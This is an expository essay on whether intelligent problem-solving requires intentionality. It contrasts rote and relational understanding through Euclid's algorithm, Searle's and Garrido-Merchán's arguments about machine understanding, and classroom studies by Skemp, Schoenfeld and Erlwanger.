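# Does Intelligent Problem-Solving Require Intentionality? The Argument from the Student Who Memorises a Method

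## What do intentionality, understanding and intelligence mean here?

A student can pass an examination on fractions by memorising the rule that to divide by a fraction, you turn it upside down and multiply. Asked for 3/4 ÷ 2/5, the student writes 3/4 × 5/2 = 15/8 and gets full marks. This student, called the rote student here, cannot say why the rule works and would not think to use it when asked how many two-fifths-litre glasses a three-quarter-litre jug will fill.

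Some philosophers and computer scientists compare machines to the student who memorises a method. They argue that a machine gets correct answers by following a procedure, so nothing in it needs to understand the problem or even be about it. Philosophers call "being about" something intentionality, and the dispute is over whether intelligent problem-solving requires it. People on both sides use "understanding" and "intelligence" in more than one sense, often without saying which they mean, so this section defines the terms first.

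### Intentionality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intentionality* defines the term as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, to represent them or to stand for them. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a fear of snakes is about snakes. Vague anxiety felt for no reason does not seem to be about anything, though philosophers disagree about such cases.

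Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He took the term from medieval logicians, who used the Latin *intentio* for a concept. The word comes from the verb *tendere*, which suggests a mind aiming at objects as an archer aims at a target. Brentano made three claims. The first is that a mental state points at something other than itself. The second is that this object has "intentional inexistence", a phrase scholars still argue over because it could mean that the object exists inside the mind or that it need not exist at all. The third is that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality, which makes it the mark of the mental. The third claim has been the most influential and the most opposed.

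Aboutness is an unusual relation because a person can think about something that does not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not. People can also think about dinosaurs, which are extinct, and numbers, which have no location. It also matters how someone thinks of the object. Suppose Ava sees the planet Hesperus and believes that it is shining. She has also heard of Phosphorus, which she takes for a different planet and does not believe is shining. Both names refer to Venus. So we can know exactly which object a person's belief is about without knowing how that person conceives of it.

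None of this concerns doing things on purpose. An intention is one kind of mental state with intentionality, and there are many others: the belief that it rained yesterday is about yesterday's rain, and nobody intends yesterday's rain. Someone who asks whether a machine's problem-solving requires intentionality is therefore not asking whether the machine meant to solve the problem. (Logicians have a further word, "intension" with an s, for a feature of words and sentences. It is a different thing again.)

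### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

The word "rain" is about rain too, but words do not have minds, and neither do books, signposts or pictures. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *intentionality as the mark of the mental* gives the usual explanation, which is that a book's sentences get their aboutness from the people who write and read them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains pictures and signposts the same way.

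The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) distinguished three cases. A thought about rain has original intentionality, which Searle also called intrinsic, because it is about rain whether or not anybody else interprets it. The word "rain" has derived intentionality, because it is about rain only through English speakers' use of it, and they could have used a different word. A thermostat that "wants" the room to be warmer has as-if intentionality, which Searle did not consider intentionality at all. Saying that it "wants" this is a figure of speech about a switch that closes when the temperature drops. Searle's own examples of the three cases were a thirsty man, a French sentence that means "I am very thirsty", and a dry lawn described as "thirsty" because it will soak up water.

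Derived and as-if intentionality are easy to confuse because both terms are applied to things without minds. A thermostat can illustrate the difference. The "20" on its dial has derived intentionality, since it stands for twenty degrees because the manufacturer and the household read it that way. If someone says the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, the intentionality is only as-if. The thermostat doesn't want anything, and anyone who takes the description literally is mistaken.

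Searle thought computers were like words, in that people can interpret a computer's states as having content but the states have no original intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, many philosophers accept this distinction between original and derived intentionality, including Jerry Fodor, who disagreed with Searle about much else. Daniel Dennett rejected it. He argued that natural selection produced human minds, so human aboutness is as derived as anything else's, and that talk of beliefs and desires is justified wherever it helps to predict what a system will do. On other theories, symbols get their meaning from causal connections or from a history of selection, with no interpreter needed. All these views can define original intentionality as aboutness that does not depend on anyone else's interpretation, while disagreeing about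 what has it, or whether anything does.

### Understanding and consciousness

The more demanding notion of understanding comes from Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), who call it "strong" in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*. It requires a conscious subject who encounters a sign, gives it a meaning, and is aware of doing so. They describe understanding as a "non-blind processing of signs" because the subject has both the sign and a representation of it as meaning something.

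They expect the objection that so high a bar excludes machines before anyone has examined one. They reply that they did not invent the definition to exclude machines, but drew it from observing how humans, and probably other animals, understand things. That is a fair account of where the definition came from, but it does not help much in checking whether a machine, or another person, meets it. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024), which groups together several writers who require consciousness as well as accurate performance, suggests borrowing the tests for consciousness that psychologists and neuroscientists use, in particular the search for its neural correlates. These are hard to look for in a machine because it has no neurons.

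Functional understanding is the ability to explain, apply, adapt and connect what one knows, whatever it feels like. In the fractions example, a student with functional understanding can explain that 3/4 ÷ 2/5 is the number of two-fifths in three-quarters. There are five two-fifths in 2, so there are 5/2 of them in 1, and three-quarters must contain three-quarters of that number, or 3/4 × 5/2. This is why the rule is to turn the second fraction over. The student also recognises that the rule applies to the jug question, and notices when a similar-looking question requires multiplication instead. This understanding comes in degrees, and a teacher can look for it by asking questions.

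Consciousness here means experience, such as what it is like to feel pain or smell coffee. The American philosopher Ned Block calls this phenomenal consciousness and distinguishes it from access consciousness, which a state has if it is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. Access consciousness is close to functional understanding because it concerns what a state can be used for. Strong understanding also requires phenomenal consciousness, at least on the natural reading of Garrido-Merchán and Blanco, who describe meaning as a felt quality that people perceive and machines do not.

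So strong understanding requires consciousness by definition, while functional understanding leaves the matter open. Philosophers often illustrate this with a zombie, an imagined being that behaves exactly as a person does but has no experience. A zombie that taught fractions well would have functional understanding but not strong understanding. It is also possible to be conscious without understanding anything, as a person with toothache might be. Searle came to tie understanding closely to consciousness, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on his argument points out, those who disagree with him can hold that a program might understand without being conscious, and that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding a word of English. The feeling of having understood is separate too, since students can feel they have understood something and then get the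 next question wrong.

A mental state can also be intentional without being conscious. A man in deep sleep still believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and his belief is about Berlin. Searle accepted such cases but held that an intentional state must at least be capable of becoming conscious.

### Two senses of intelligence

Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers about seventy definitions. Of the eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and other collective sources, twelve mention understanding or comprehension, but none of the eighteen from researchers in artificial intelligence do. The AI researchers mostly talk about goals, as when Marvin Minsky defines intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems".

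Legg and Hutter's own definition is of this type: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They based it on what the definitions had in common: an agent dealing with its surroundings, some standard of success, and the capacity to adapt when the goal or the surroundings change. They think understanding is implicit in this definition because it is one of the things that help an agent succeed. That makes understanding a means to intelligence and leaves open whether other means would be enough.

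In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent broadly enough to include things quite unlike people. They count a thing as an agent if we can describe it as taking in information about its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators, such as motors. Its behaviour can be described as a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. A rational agent picks the action that it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. Their first example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If it earns a point for each clean square at each moment and loses none for moving, it is a rational agent. They admit that even a pocket calculator displaying "4" after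 "2 + 2 =" would count as an agent, though they see little use in describing it that way.

The range of tasks that intelligence must cover makes a large difference. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle carrying a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle continues to the nest and goes through the motions of plugging it without the ball. Its routine works very well in the environment where it evolved but is useless after a small change, so the beetle should score low on Legg and Hutter's definition. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco use a narrower concept, computational intelligence, which is the ability to learn from data how to solve a specific task efficiently and accurately. A system could have a lot of computational intelligence but little intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense.

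In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses "intelligence" in the other sense, to mean "something like the possession of thought or reason". He warns that this is not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another, and a slow thinker has it as much as a quick one. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist is his example of something that lacks it. The program, some two hundred lines long, searched for key words such as "father" and returned a stock question. It did this well enough in short conversations that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block still judges it to be wholly without intelligence, because of how it produced its replies.

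He allows that an intelligent system may process information differently from a human. If Martians behaved as people do but processed information quite differently, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. But he holds that some kinds of processing disqualify a system. He argues that no amount of sensible behaviour is enough by itself, using the example of an imagined machine that looks up all its replies in a stored list.

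Intelligence in Block's sense involves thought, and thoughts are about things, so this definition more or less guarantees that intelligent problem-solving requires intentionality. The task sense has no such implication, so anyone using it has to settle the question some other way.

### Algorithm, syntax and semantics

An algorithm, or method, is a finite procedure that gives the answer to every question of a given kind. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for arranging and changing them based only on their form. Semantics is what the symbols mean.

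Garrido-Merchán and Blanco give an example from older, rule-based AI. A programmer stores the statement that a dog is an animal and the rule that every animal is a living being. When a user asks for a living being, the program returns "dog". If we replace "dog" with "zog" and "animal" with "blib" throughout, users no longer understand the answer, but the program works exactly as before, because it matches strings of letters and the replacement doesn't change the pattern of matches.

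The same can happen when a person carries out the algorithm. In 1948 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, described a "paper machine" for chess, a list of simple written instructions that a human operator follows to produce moves. The operator need not know how to play, or even that the instructions are about chess, and can treat "N–QB7" as meaningless marks. Such an operator has thoughts with original intentionality about the slips of paper and the next instruction, but none about the game.

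The rote student is not quite in that position, since she knows that the paper is about fractions. A more ordinary case separates aboutness from understanding. A woman has a friend who is writing a thesis on the Atiyah–Singer index theorem. She hopes that the theorem will not take her friend another year, wonders who Singer was, and believes, correctly, that the theorem is true. All these thoughts are her own, and they are about the theorem without anyone else having to interpret them, but she could not state the theorem. She has original intentionality here without functional understanding or any conscious grasp of what the theorem means.

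Cases like hers happen every day, so we know that a person can have one without the other. The zombie who teaches fractions is only imaginary, and being able to imagine it is weaker evidence that functional understanding can exist without experience. Ava could imagine Hesperus shining while Phosphorus was dark, but this is impossible because they are the same planet. Someone who thinks that functional understanding always comes with experience can therefore agree that the two ideas differ and still deny that such a teacher is possible.

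## How does the argument from algorithms run, and what does it prove?

Euclid's method finds the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. Divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder. Then divide the smaller number by that remainder, and carry on in the same way until nothing is left over. The last number you divided by is the answer. For 252 and 105 the working is:

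252 = 2 × 105 + 42

105 = 2 × 42 + 21

42 = 2 × 21 + 0

So the answer is 21. A pupil who can do long division will get this right every time without knowing what a common divisor is. She might think of it as a game in which the numbers shrink and the last one left is the answer.

The method works because any number that divides both 252 and 105 also divides 42, which is 252 minus two 105s. Conversely, any number that divides both 105 and 42 also divides 252. The two pairs therefore have the same common divisors, and every later pair has them too. The remainders keep getting smaller, so the process has to stop, and here it stops when 21 divides 42 exactly. Someone had to understand this to know the method was reliable. The pupil doesn't have to, because the method gives the right answer whether or not the person using it knows why.

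The pupil isn't reciting stored answers either. *Artificial Intelligence in Humans* (2013) compares a person who has memorised all 10,000 products of two-digit numbers with a student who has learned a multiplication procedure that nobody explained. It asks whether the student is much better off, apart from having less to remember. The student has at least one other advantage, because the procedure also works on numbers with more than two digits. Similarly, Euclid's method works for every pair of positive whole numbers, which no finite list could cover. The pupil can therefore answer questions that nobody has asked before, still without knowing what they mean.

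### Garrido-Merchán and Blanco's argument

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco argue along these lines about AI systems. They don't number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. A sequence of steps can solve a computational problem, and a machine can infer those steps from data.
2. Carrying out the steps requires no grasp of what the data or the task means.
3. Steps of this kind fully explain the behaviour of present machines.
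4. If two explanations account for the same behaviour, we should prefer the one that assumes less.
5. So we should not attribute understanding to present machines.

The understanding in the conclusion is strong understanding.

In the Euclid example, a person worked out the steps and taught them to the pupil. Premise 1 goes further, because in machine learning a program works them out. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco give the example of a company that wants to predict salaries from experience, education, working hours and sector. The program uses a formula that gives each factor a weight, and it picks the weights that produce the smallest errors on the salaries of existing employees. If pay changes, the company supplies new data and gets new weights. Nothing in the program has to know that the numbers are salaries. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco describe a neural network as a more elaborate version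 of the same thing. Each of its many units transforms a weighted sum of its inputs, and training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

The argument depends on all these programs, old and new, running as finite sequences of instructions. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules, could therefore run any of them. The examples include the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Both are now several generations old, but this does little to weaken the argument, since newer models also run as sequences of instructions on computers.

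### The panda and the gibbon

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco also offer some empirical evidence, from pictures altered to make a network misclassify them. In a 2014 experiment by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, a network correctly classified a photograph of a panda. The researchers then added a faint pattern that looks like random noise. A person still sees a panda in the altered photograph, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco conclude that the network had picked up spurious correlations and did not understand what it means to be a panda.

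One reply is that human perception goes wrong too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, but nobody concludes from this that the viewer doesn't understand length.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, make a similar reply on behalf of language models, using errors of memory and reading. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream, wake" often say confidently that it included "sleep". When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a failure is evidence against an ability only if no equally good explanation leaves the ability intact. For example,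 a language model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may have received the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of separate letters, in which case the error doesn't show that it can't count.

So being fooled isn't enough to show a lack of understanding. But the human and machine cases differ. Most people who answer "two" will see their mistake when reminded of Noah, whereas the panda classifier can't reconsider its answer, because it produces only a label and a confidence score. People also aren't fooled by this particular picture. The experiment is good evidence that the network relied on features of the image that people don't use, and fair evidence that it had little understanding of what a panda is. It is much weaker evidence about machines in general because, as Block's Martians illustrate, a system can process information differently from humans and still understand.

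Garrido-Merchán and Blanco accept that training can make networks resist such attacks, but they say a resistant network would still lack understanding because it would have no experience of what its representations mean. This makes the panda example less important than it seems. If failing to resist an attack is evidence against understanding, then resisting one must be at least some evidence for it. If resisting would count for nothing, their real argument is about consciousness, and they could have made it without the panda example.

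### Are intelligence and consciousness independent?

The exam student does not appear in that paper, or in a related one, Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras's *Can Computational Intelligence Model Phenomenal Consciousness?* (2023). The related paper's closest example is a program that can beat any human at chess without being aware of doing so. An earlier version, *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022), explains that the program wins by searching through moves or by using patterns learned from past data. In their view, the program does not understand chess, because it has no experience of playing.

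Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras claim that computational intelligence and phenomenal consciousness are independent. In other words, knowing how good something is at solving problems tells you nothing about whether it is conscious. If C stands for whether a thing is conscious and I for its computational intelligence, they write this as

IG(C, I) = 0

where IG is the information gained about one by learning the other. They are arguing against Bertrand Russell, who held that we infer other people's thoughts from behaviour that resembles our own.

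They cite evidence that some comatose people are conscious, though these people would score zero on any intelligence test. GPT-3 does well on such tests, but they take it to lack awareness. Their favourite case comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a vast crowd forms a computer, with each person acting as a transistor. The crowd could run any program, but the authors say it would not be conscious as a whole, citing theories on which consciousness needs physical connections between the parts.

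If we accept these cases, they show that problem-solving and consciousness do not always occur together. The calculation does not establish the stronger claim that they are independent. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras treat every human as certainly conscious and every system with no biological likeness to a human brain as certainly not conscious. Within each group, learning how intelligent something is cannot change the probability that it is conscious, because that probability is already one or zero. It can change the probability once the groups are mixed. Suppose we give a hard test to 100 people and 100 machines, and 20 of the people and 80 of the machines pass. On these assumptions, half of those who took the test are conscious, but only a fifth of those who passed are. Passing would be evidence against consciousness, so intelligence and consciousness would not be independent.

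A bigger difficulty is that they openly assume no present machine is conscious. They also write that science can give no clue about consciousness in a system without a brain or nervous system. That is a reason to be unsure about machines, and it is hard to reconcile with a probability of zero. They do leave the question open for future neuromorphic hardware. The independence of intelligence and consciousness wouldn't help them much here, because it would mean that a machine's intelligence is no evidence either way about whether it is conscious.

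### Three claims

The pupil in the Euclid example shows that it is possible to solve some problems correctly without understanding them. It does not follow that no intelligent problem-solving requires intentionality, or that machines that solve problems do not understand them.

To establish the machine claim, we need to know something about the machine itself, beyond the fact that its task can be done without understanding. A mathematician who uses Euclid's method on 252 and 105 writes the same three lines as the pupil, but she understands them. We would be wrong to infer that she has no understanding from the fact that the lines can be written without it.

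The general claim extends a point about some problems to all of them. Finding a common divisor without understanding is easy because somebody has already supplied a method. Inventing the method may still require understanding, and the pupil's success has no bearing on that. The general claim also shifts from understanding to intentionality. Like the operator of Turing's paper machine, the pupil has thoughts about the marks in front of her and the next step, so she is not an example of solving a problem without intentionality. A computer running Euclid's method might be one, but only if it has no intentionality, which is part of what is in dispute.

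A definition can also lead to something like the general claim. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to generate more examples of it. A system is intelligent about a concept to the extent that the chosen tests cannot distinguish its products from the original examples. By this standard, a simple program that solves calculus problems correctly is highly intelligent about calculus, though Ng points out that few people would call it conscious. Even a system that relies heavily on memorised answers can qualify. This is a workable way to measure performance, but consciousness is unnecessary here because the definition leaves it out. Block similarly makes thought necessary by including it in his definition. Ng's definition also does not directly concern intentionality.

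### Does the economy argument apply to brains too?

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco need the economy step because the modest claim alone doesn't support a conclusion about machines. If the algorithm's steps already explain everything a machine does, supposing that it also understands adds nothing to the explanation, so we shouldn't suppose it. We reason the same way when we deny that a thermostat literally wants the room to be warmer.

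But brains seem to be mechanisms too. Suppose neuroscientists could trace a mathematician's answer from the light entering her eye, through the firing of her brain cells, to the movement of her pen. Their explanation would not mention understanding, so by the same reasoning we should conclude that she has none. *Towards a Hierarchical Model of Consciousness, Intelligence, Mind and Body* argues more generally that as long as we think of human cognition as a biological mechanism, we have no basis for rejecting thinking machines in principle. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) finds a similar worry in discussions of Turing's test for machine intelligence. The mechanisms behind human intelligence may turn out to be of the same order as those in computers, which would call human intelligence into question.

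Garrido-Merchán and Blanco answer from the phenomenology of human understanding, or what it is like to understand something. A person who suddenly grasps a mathematical idea after struggling with it knows the difference between the two states. We therefore have to account for this experience as well as behaviour in humans, but only for behaviour in machines. They suspect that we also need understanding to explain what people do, but they leave that question aside.

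This is a good answer for anyone thinking about her own mind, since she doesn't find out that she understands something by watching what she does. It is less good for other people's minds, because she can't observe their moments of insight, only what they say and do and how their bodies work. To credit them with understanding, she has to argue by analogy from her own case, which is roughly Russell's argument. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras call that argument a fallacy, yet they appeal to Russell in their 2023 paper when they treat humans as conscious. They could say that other people have brains like hers and computers don't. That may be a good reason for treating people and computers differently, but it is separate from economy and needs its own defence.

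The economy step also depends on which kind of understanding we mean. Functional understanding is an ability, and a list of the steps may describe how the machine comes to have it. A complete account of a calculator's circuits doesn't show that the calculator can't add. However much we know about a machine's circuits, we have to test it to find out whether it can explain and adapt what it knows. Strong understanding requires experience. Correct answers alone give us little reason to suppose that a machine has any experience, but that doesn't show that it has none. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco seem to accept this when they say that subjective properties might emerge in very complex systems and that nobody can assess the matter with certainty at present. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they say that present systems are incapable of grasping anything at all, which is a stronger claim than economy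 can support.

Their second argument doesn't use economy. It rests on two conditionals, which they say work as axioms in practice. The first is that a machine capable of strong understanding must be able to combine rules with intuitions, where an intuition is an immediate grasp of something rather than the result of a computation. The second is that if semantics cannot be reduced to syntax, a machine cannot understand. If understanding requires something that no computation provides, and machines only compute, it follows that machines cannot understand, and no actual machine has to be examined to reach that conclusion.

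Garrido-Merchán and Blanco acknowledge that a critic could accuse them of apriorism for this. They defend where their definition came from, and they also reply that future research might find a way to build subjectivity into a machine. The second reply helps them more because it limits the conclusion to present systems. But it also weakens the axiom about semantics and syntax. They say that the two seem irreducible "in the present stage of human knowledge", which describes what we can't yet explain and may not stay true.

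*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) is bolder, claiming to show a priori that computation cannot produce understanding in any possible system, whether it uses neural networks, Bayesian networks or causal reasoning. Such a claim needs an argument about computation as such, and the best-known one is Searle's Chinese room. Economy could not support the claim, because it only helps us choose between explanations of what we have already observed.

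### Four positions

Does intelligent problem-solving require intentionality, and do machines have intentionality? People can answer yes or no to each question, which gives four positions.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) answers yes to both. It identifies intentionality with the existence of F, a finite structure that generates correct answers across some range of questions. For Euclid's method, F would be the short procedure that works for any pair of numbers. The paper rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality, and holds that F is all there is to intentionality in brains and computers. It says that current language models pass its test for having F. This view seems to imply that a few lines of code for Euclid's method have intentionality in the same sense as a person. Many philosophers would say that this changes the meaning of "intentionality".

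*In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) holds that an action is intelligent only if whoever performs it understands what it means, and that neural networks lack this understanding. It compares them to the workshops of Dafen in China, which mass-produce copies of van Gogh and Monet. The comparison is imperfect, because the copyists presumably know what they are painting. On this view, the chess program may win every game without being intelligent.

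In their two papers, Garrido-Merchán and co-authors answer no to both questions, at least by implication, since they discuss understanding and consciousness more than intentionality. They take intelligence to be the ability to solve tasks, and they hold that machines have a great deal of it even though nothing that goes on inside a machine means anything to it.

The remaining position is that problem-solving doesn't require intentionality but machines have it anyway, much as the mathematician understands Euclid's method though she could have got the answer without understanding it. Grzankowski and colleagues leave room for this position. They think we can reasonably credit language models with beliefs and desires if we understand these states in an undemanding way, though they urge more caution about consciousness. They don't say that a system would need beliefs to do the same work. Cappelen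 and Dever go further. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent on a par with humans, and that it knows, believes and wants things. This would mean that machines have intentionality, but it leaves open whether problem-solving requires it.

| | Machines have intentionality | Machines lack intentionality |
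|---|---|---|
| **Problem-solving requires it** | *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* | *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* |
| **Problem-solving does not require it** | Compatible with Grzankowski and colleagues | Garrido-Merchán and Blanco; Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras |

*An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) does not fit neatly into the table. It defines understanding without mentioning consciousness and holds that computers could achieve it in principle, but that the statistics of language are not enough to produce it. It also warns that a model might meet the paper's criteria for understanding without understanding anything, which is close to the modest claim.

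Where someone belongs in the table can also depend on what they mean by "intelligent". Garrido-Merchán and Blanco say that machines have computational intelligence, which needs no understanding, but are not truly intelligent in a psychological sense, which requires an internal mental state. Their view of what machines can do is the same in both cases, but it puts them in the bottom right if "intelligent" has the first sense and in the top right, with the critic of the Dafen workshops, if it has the second.

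## What does a student who memorised the method lack?

The pupil who has learned Euclid's method can find the largest common divisor of 252 and 105. Suppose someone now asks her to find the largest square tile that will cover a floor of 252 by 105 centimetres without cutting, and to say how many tiles it takes. The tile must fit a whole number of times along each side, so its length has to divide both 252 and 105, and the largest number that does is 21. Twelve tiles fit along one side and five along the other, which makes 60.

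The pupil did the hard part of the floor question when she worked out the 21. But the question doesn't mention divisors, and if she thinks of the method as a game in which numbers shrink, she has no reason to use it here. The question is a transfer test, which changes the form or setting of a familiar problem so that only someone who sees why the method works should be able to adapt it.

### Answers, methods, reasons and uses

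A pupil who has memorised the answers has a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each question with its answer. If the teacher changes 252 to 250, she can't answer, but the student who memorised the method gets 5.

A pupil who knows why the method works could show it on the floor itself. If she marks off two squares of side 105, a strip 42 by 105 is left. Any tile that fits both sides of the floor exactly also fits these squares, so it must fit the strip. Two squares of side 42 come off the strip and leave a piece 42 by 21, which is two squares of side 21. These steps correspond to the three lines of Euclid's working. She could also solve problems her teacher hadn't shown her. To find the largest equal cubes that fill a box 252 by 105 by 60, she could apply the method to 21 and 60 and get 3, because she knows that whatever divides both 252 and 105 also divides 21.

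Knowing what the method is good for means recognising that the floor question calls for it and that some similar questions don't. Suppose two bells ring together, then one rings every 252 seconds and the other every 105. When will they next ring together? The numbers are the same, but the answer is 1,260 seconds. A pupil who answers 21 has carried out the method correctly on a problem that doesn't call for it.

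Someone can know what a method is good for without knowing why it works, as a tiler might if his employer taught him Euclid's method for measuring floors. Someone can also know why a result holds without seeing when to use it. In *When Good Teaching Leads to Bad Results*, Schoenfeld (1988) describes interviews in which college students first proved a result about a circle and then had to construct that circle with a straightedge and compass. Although the proof gave them all the information they needed, nearly a third began the construction with guesses that contradicted it. Schoenfeld suspects that students come to believe proof has nothing to do with discovery. So "she doesn't understand the method" can mean that she doesn't know why it works or that she doesn't know when to use it, and teaching her one may not teach her the other.

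### What happens in classrooms

In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, the British educational psychologist Richard Skemp (1976) gives the rule for dividing fractions, "turn it upside down and multiply", as an example of "rules without reasons". He distinguishes instrumental understanding, which is having such a rule and being able to use it, from relational understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why. Skemp took the two terms from Stieg Mellin-Olsen. Until then he would not have called instrumental understanding "understanding" at all, but he noticed that many pupils and teachers do. A child who multiplies length by breadth and gets a page of right answers will sincerely say that he understands area.

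A student teacher who had doubts about this asked his class for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. They answered 300 square centimetres. When he asked why it wasn't 300 square yards, they told him that area is always in square centimetres.

Skemp helped a boy who had learned to multiply decimals by ignoring the points, multiplying the whole numbers, and then putting a point back so that the answer had as many decimal places as the two numbers together. The boy used the same method for division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6 instead of 8. He had also learned to find the third angle of a triangle by adding the other two and subtracting from 180. He got ten questions right this way, then used the method for exterior angles and got the next five wrong. The boy was sensibly extending what he knew to new cases, and Skemp didn't think he was being stupid. But the boy had no way of telling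 which cases his methods worked for.

A teacher can prevent the mistake about the field by adding a rule that both lengths must be in the same unit, but the pupil will need more rules for other cases. Skemp compares this to finding your way around a strange town by memorising routes. Each route works until you take a wrong turning, whereas someone with a map of the town in her head can work out new routes and recover from mistakes. He adds that an onlooker would find it hard to tell whether a man walking through the town was following a route or exploring to build his map. It is also hard to tell from written answers how a pupil was thinking, and Skemp thought that talking with the pupil was almost certainly the best way to find out. In the New York geometry examination that Schoenfeld studied, students got full marks for a construction if they drew the right arcs accurately enough, and nobody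 asked them to explain it.

Skemp's essay relies on anecdotes, so we can't tell from it how common these mistakes are. Schoenfeld reports figures from a US national mathematics assessment that tested a sample of 45,000 students. The 13-year-olds had to find how many army buses are needed for 1,128 soldiers if each bus holds 36. Of those who worked the problem, 70% did the long division correctly. But 29% answered "31 remainder 12", and 18% answered 31, which leaves 12 soldiers without a seat. Only 23% gave the right answer, 32.

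These students presumably knew what a bus was. Many may have stopped after the division because school exercises usually end there. Schoenfeld also describes pupils who learned to look for a key word in a problem and to subtract when they saw one such as "left". Some told interviewers that they circled the numbers and then read the problem backwards, because the key word tends to come near the end. Teachers had introduced the trick to help children make sense of the problems, but these children used it to avoid doing so.

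### The parallelogram and the water jars

The best-known transfer test in mathematics comes from the Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer. Michael Wertheimer (1996), in *A Contemporary Perspective on the Psychology of Productive Thinking*, explains that Max Wertheimer was interested in how a problem that makes little sense changes into one whose parts fit together. One of his puzzles is about a round church window one metre across. Two vertical lines, each as long as the window is high, touch its sides, and a half-circle joins them at the top and another at the bottom. The task is to find the area of wall inside this outline that needs gold paint. The two half-circles would exactly fill the window, so the painted area equals that of a square one metre on each side, which is one square metre. People who know some geometry often start instead by calculating the awkward corners around the window.

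In the parallelogram case, pupils had learned to cut a triangle off one end of the figure and move it to the other, which turns the parallelogram into a rectangle. They could reproduce the proof correctly, but when Max Wertheimer showed them a parallelogram in an unfamiliar position, or another figure to which the same argument applied, they didn't know what to do. Schoenfeld describes this as something Wertheimer saw on visits to a class. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) presents it as a comparison between pupils who learned a formula by rote and pupils who learned to see how the pieces fit together. Both groups did well on ordinary parallelograms, but only the second could manage the new figures. The rote group responded, "We haven't had that yet." Neither account gives the number of pupils, so the example illustrates the difference clearly but doesn't show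 how often rote learners fail.

In 1908, Charles Judd described an experiment that makes the comparison more directly. Two groups of children practised throwing darts at a target twelve inches under water. One group also heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes the target seem to be somewhere it isn't. The groups did equally well at twelve inches. When the target was only four inches down, the children who had heard the explanation did much better.

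But people also fail to adapt when they understand a problem. Luchins and Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring out water with three jars. The same long recipe solved five puzzles in a row: fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. Later puzzles had a much shorter solution. With jars holding 23, 49 and 3 units, for example, you can get 20 by filling the first jar and pouring off 3. The National Research Council gives typical results in which 74% of adults who had done the earlier puzzles still used the long recipe, compared with none of those who had skipped them. The first group could clearly take 3 from 23, but they had got into a habit and had no reason to drop it while it kept working.

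### Benny

A pupil can also pass tests with a wrong method. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old boy whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Children at Benny's school worked through printed exercises on their own and needed at least 80% on a test to move on. Benny was in the small group that had completed the most units.

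Benny turned fractions into decimals by adding the top number to the bottom number and then deciding where the point should go. So 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. He saw no problem with 4/11 and 11/4 both being 1.5. When he added .3 and .4 he got .07, reasoning that one digit after each point meant two in the answer. That rule is correct for multiplication, and it gave him the right answer, .024, for .2 × .3 × .4. He told Erlwanger that fractions have "100 different kinds of rules", and he thought that a very clever man had probably spent about fifty years inventing them.

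He passed because, when he scored less than 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit the answer key. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal, and that the teacher's aide would mark 2/4 wrong if the key had 1/2. He explained his low marks by inferring that his other answers were also right and only looked different from the key. He called the search for the expected answer "a wild goose chase".

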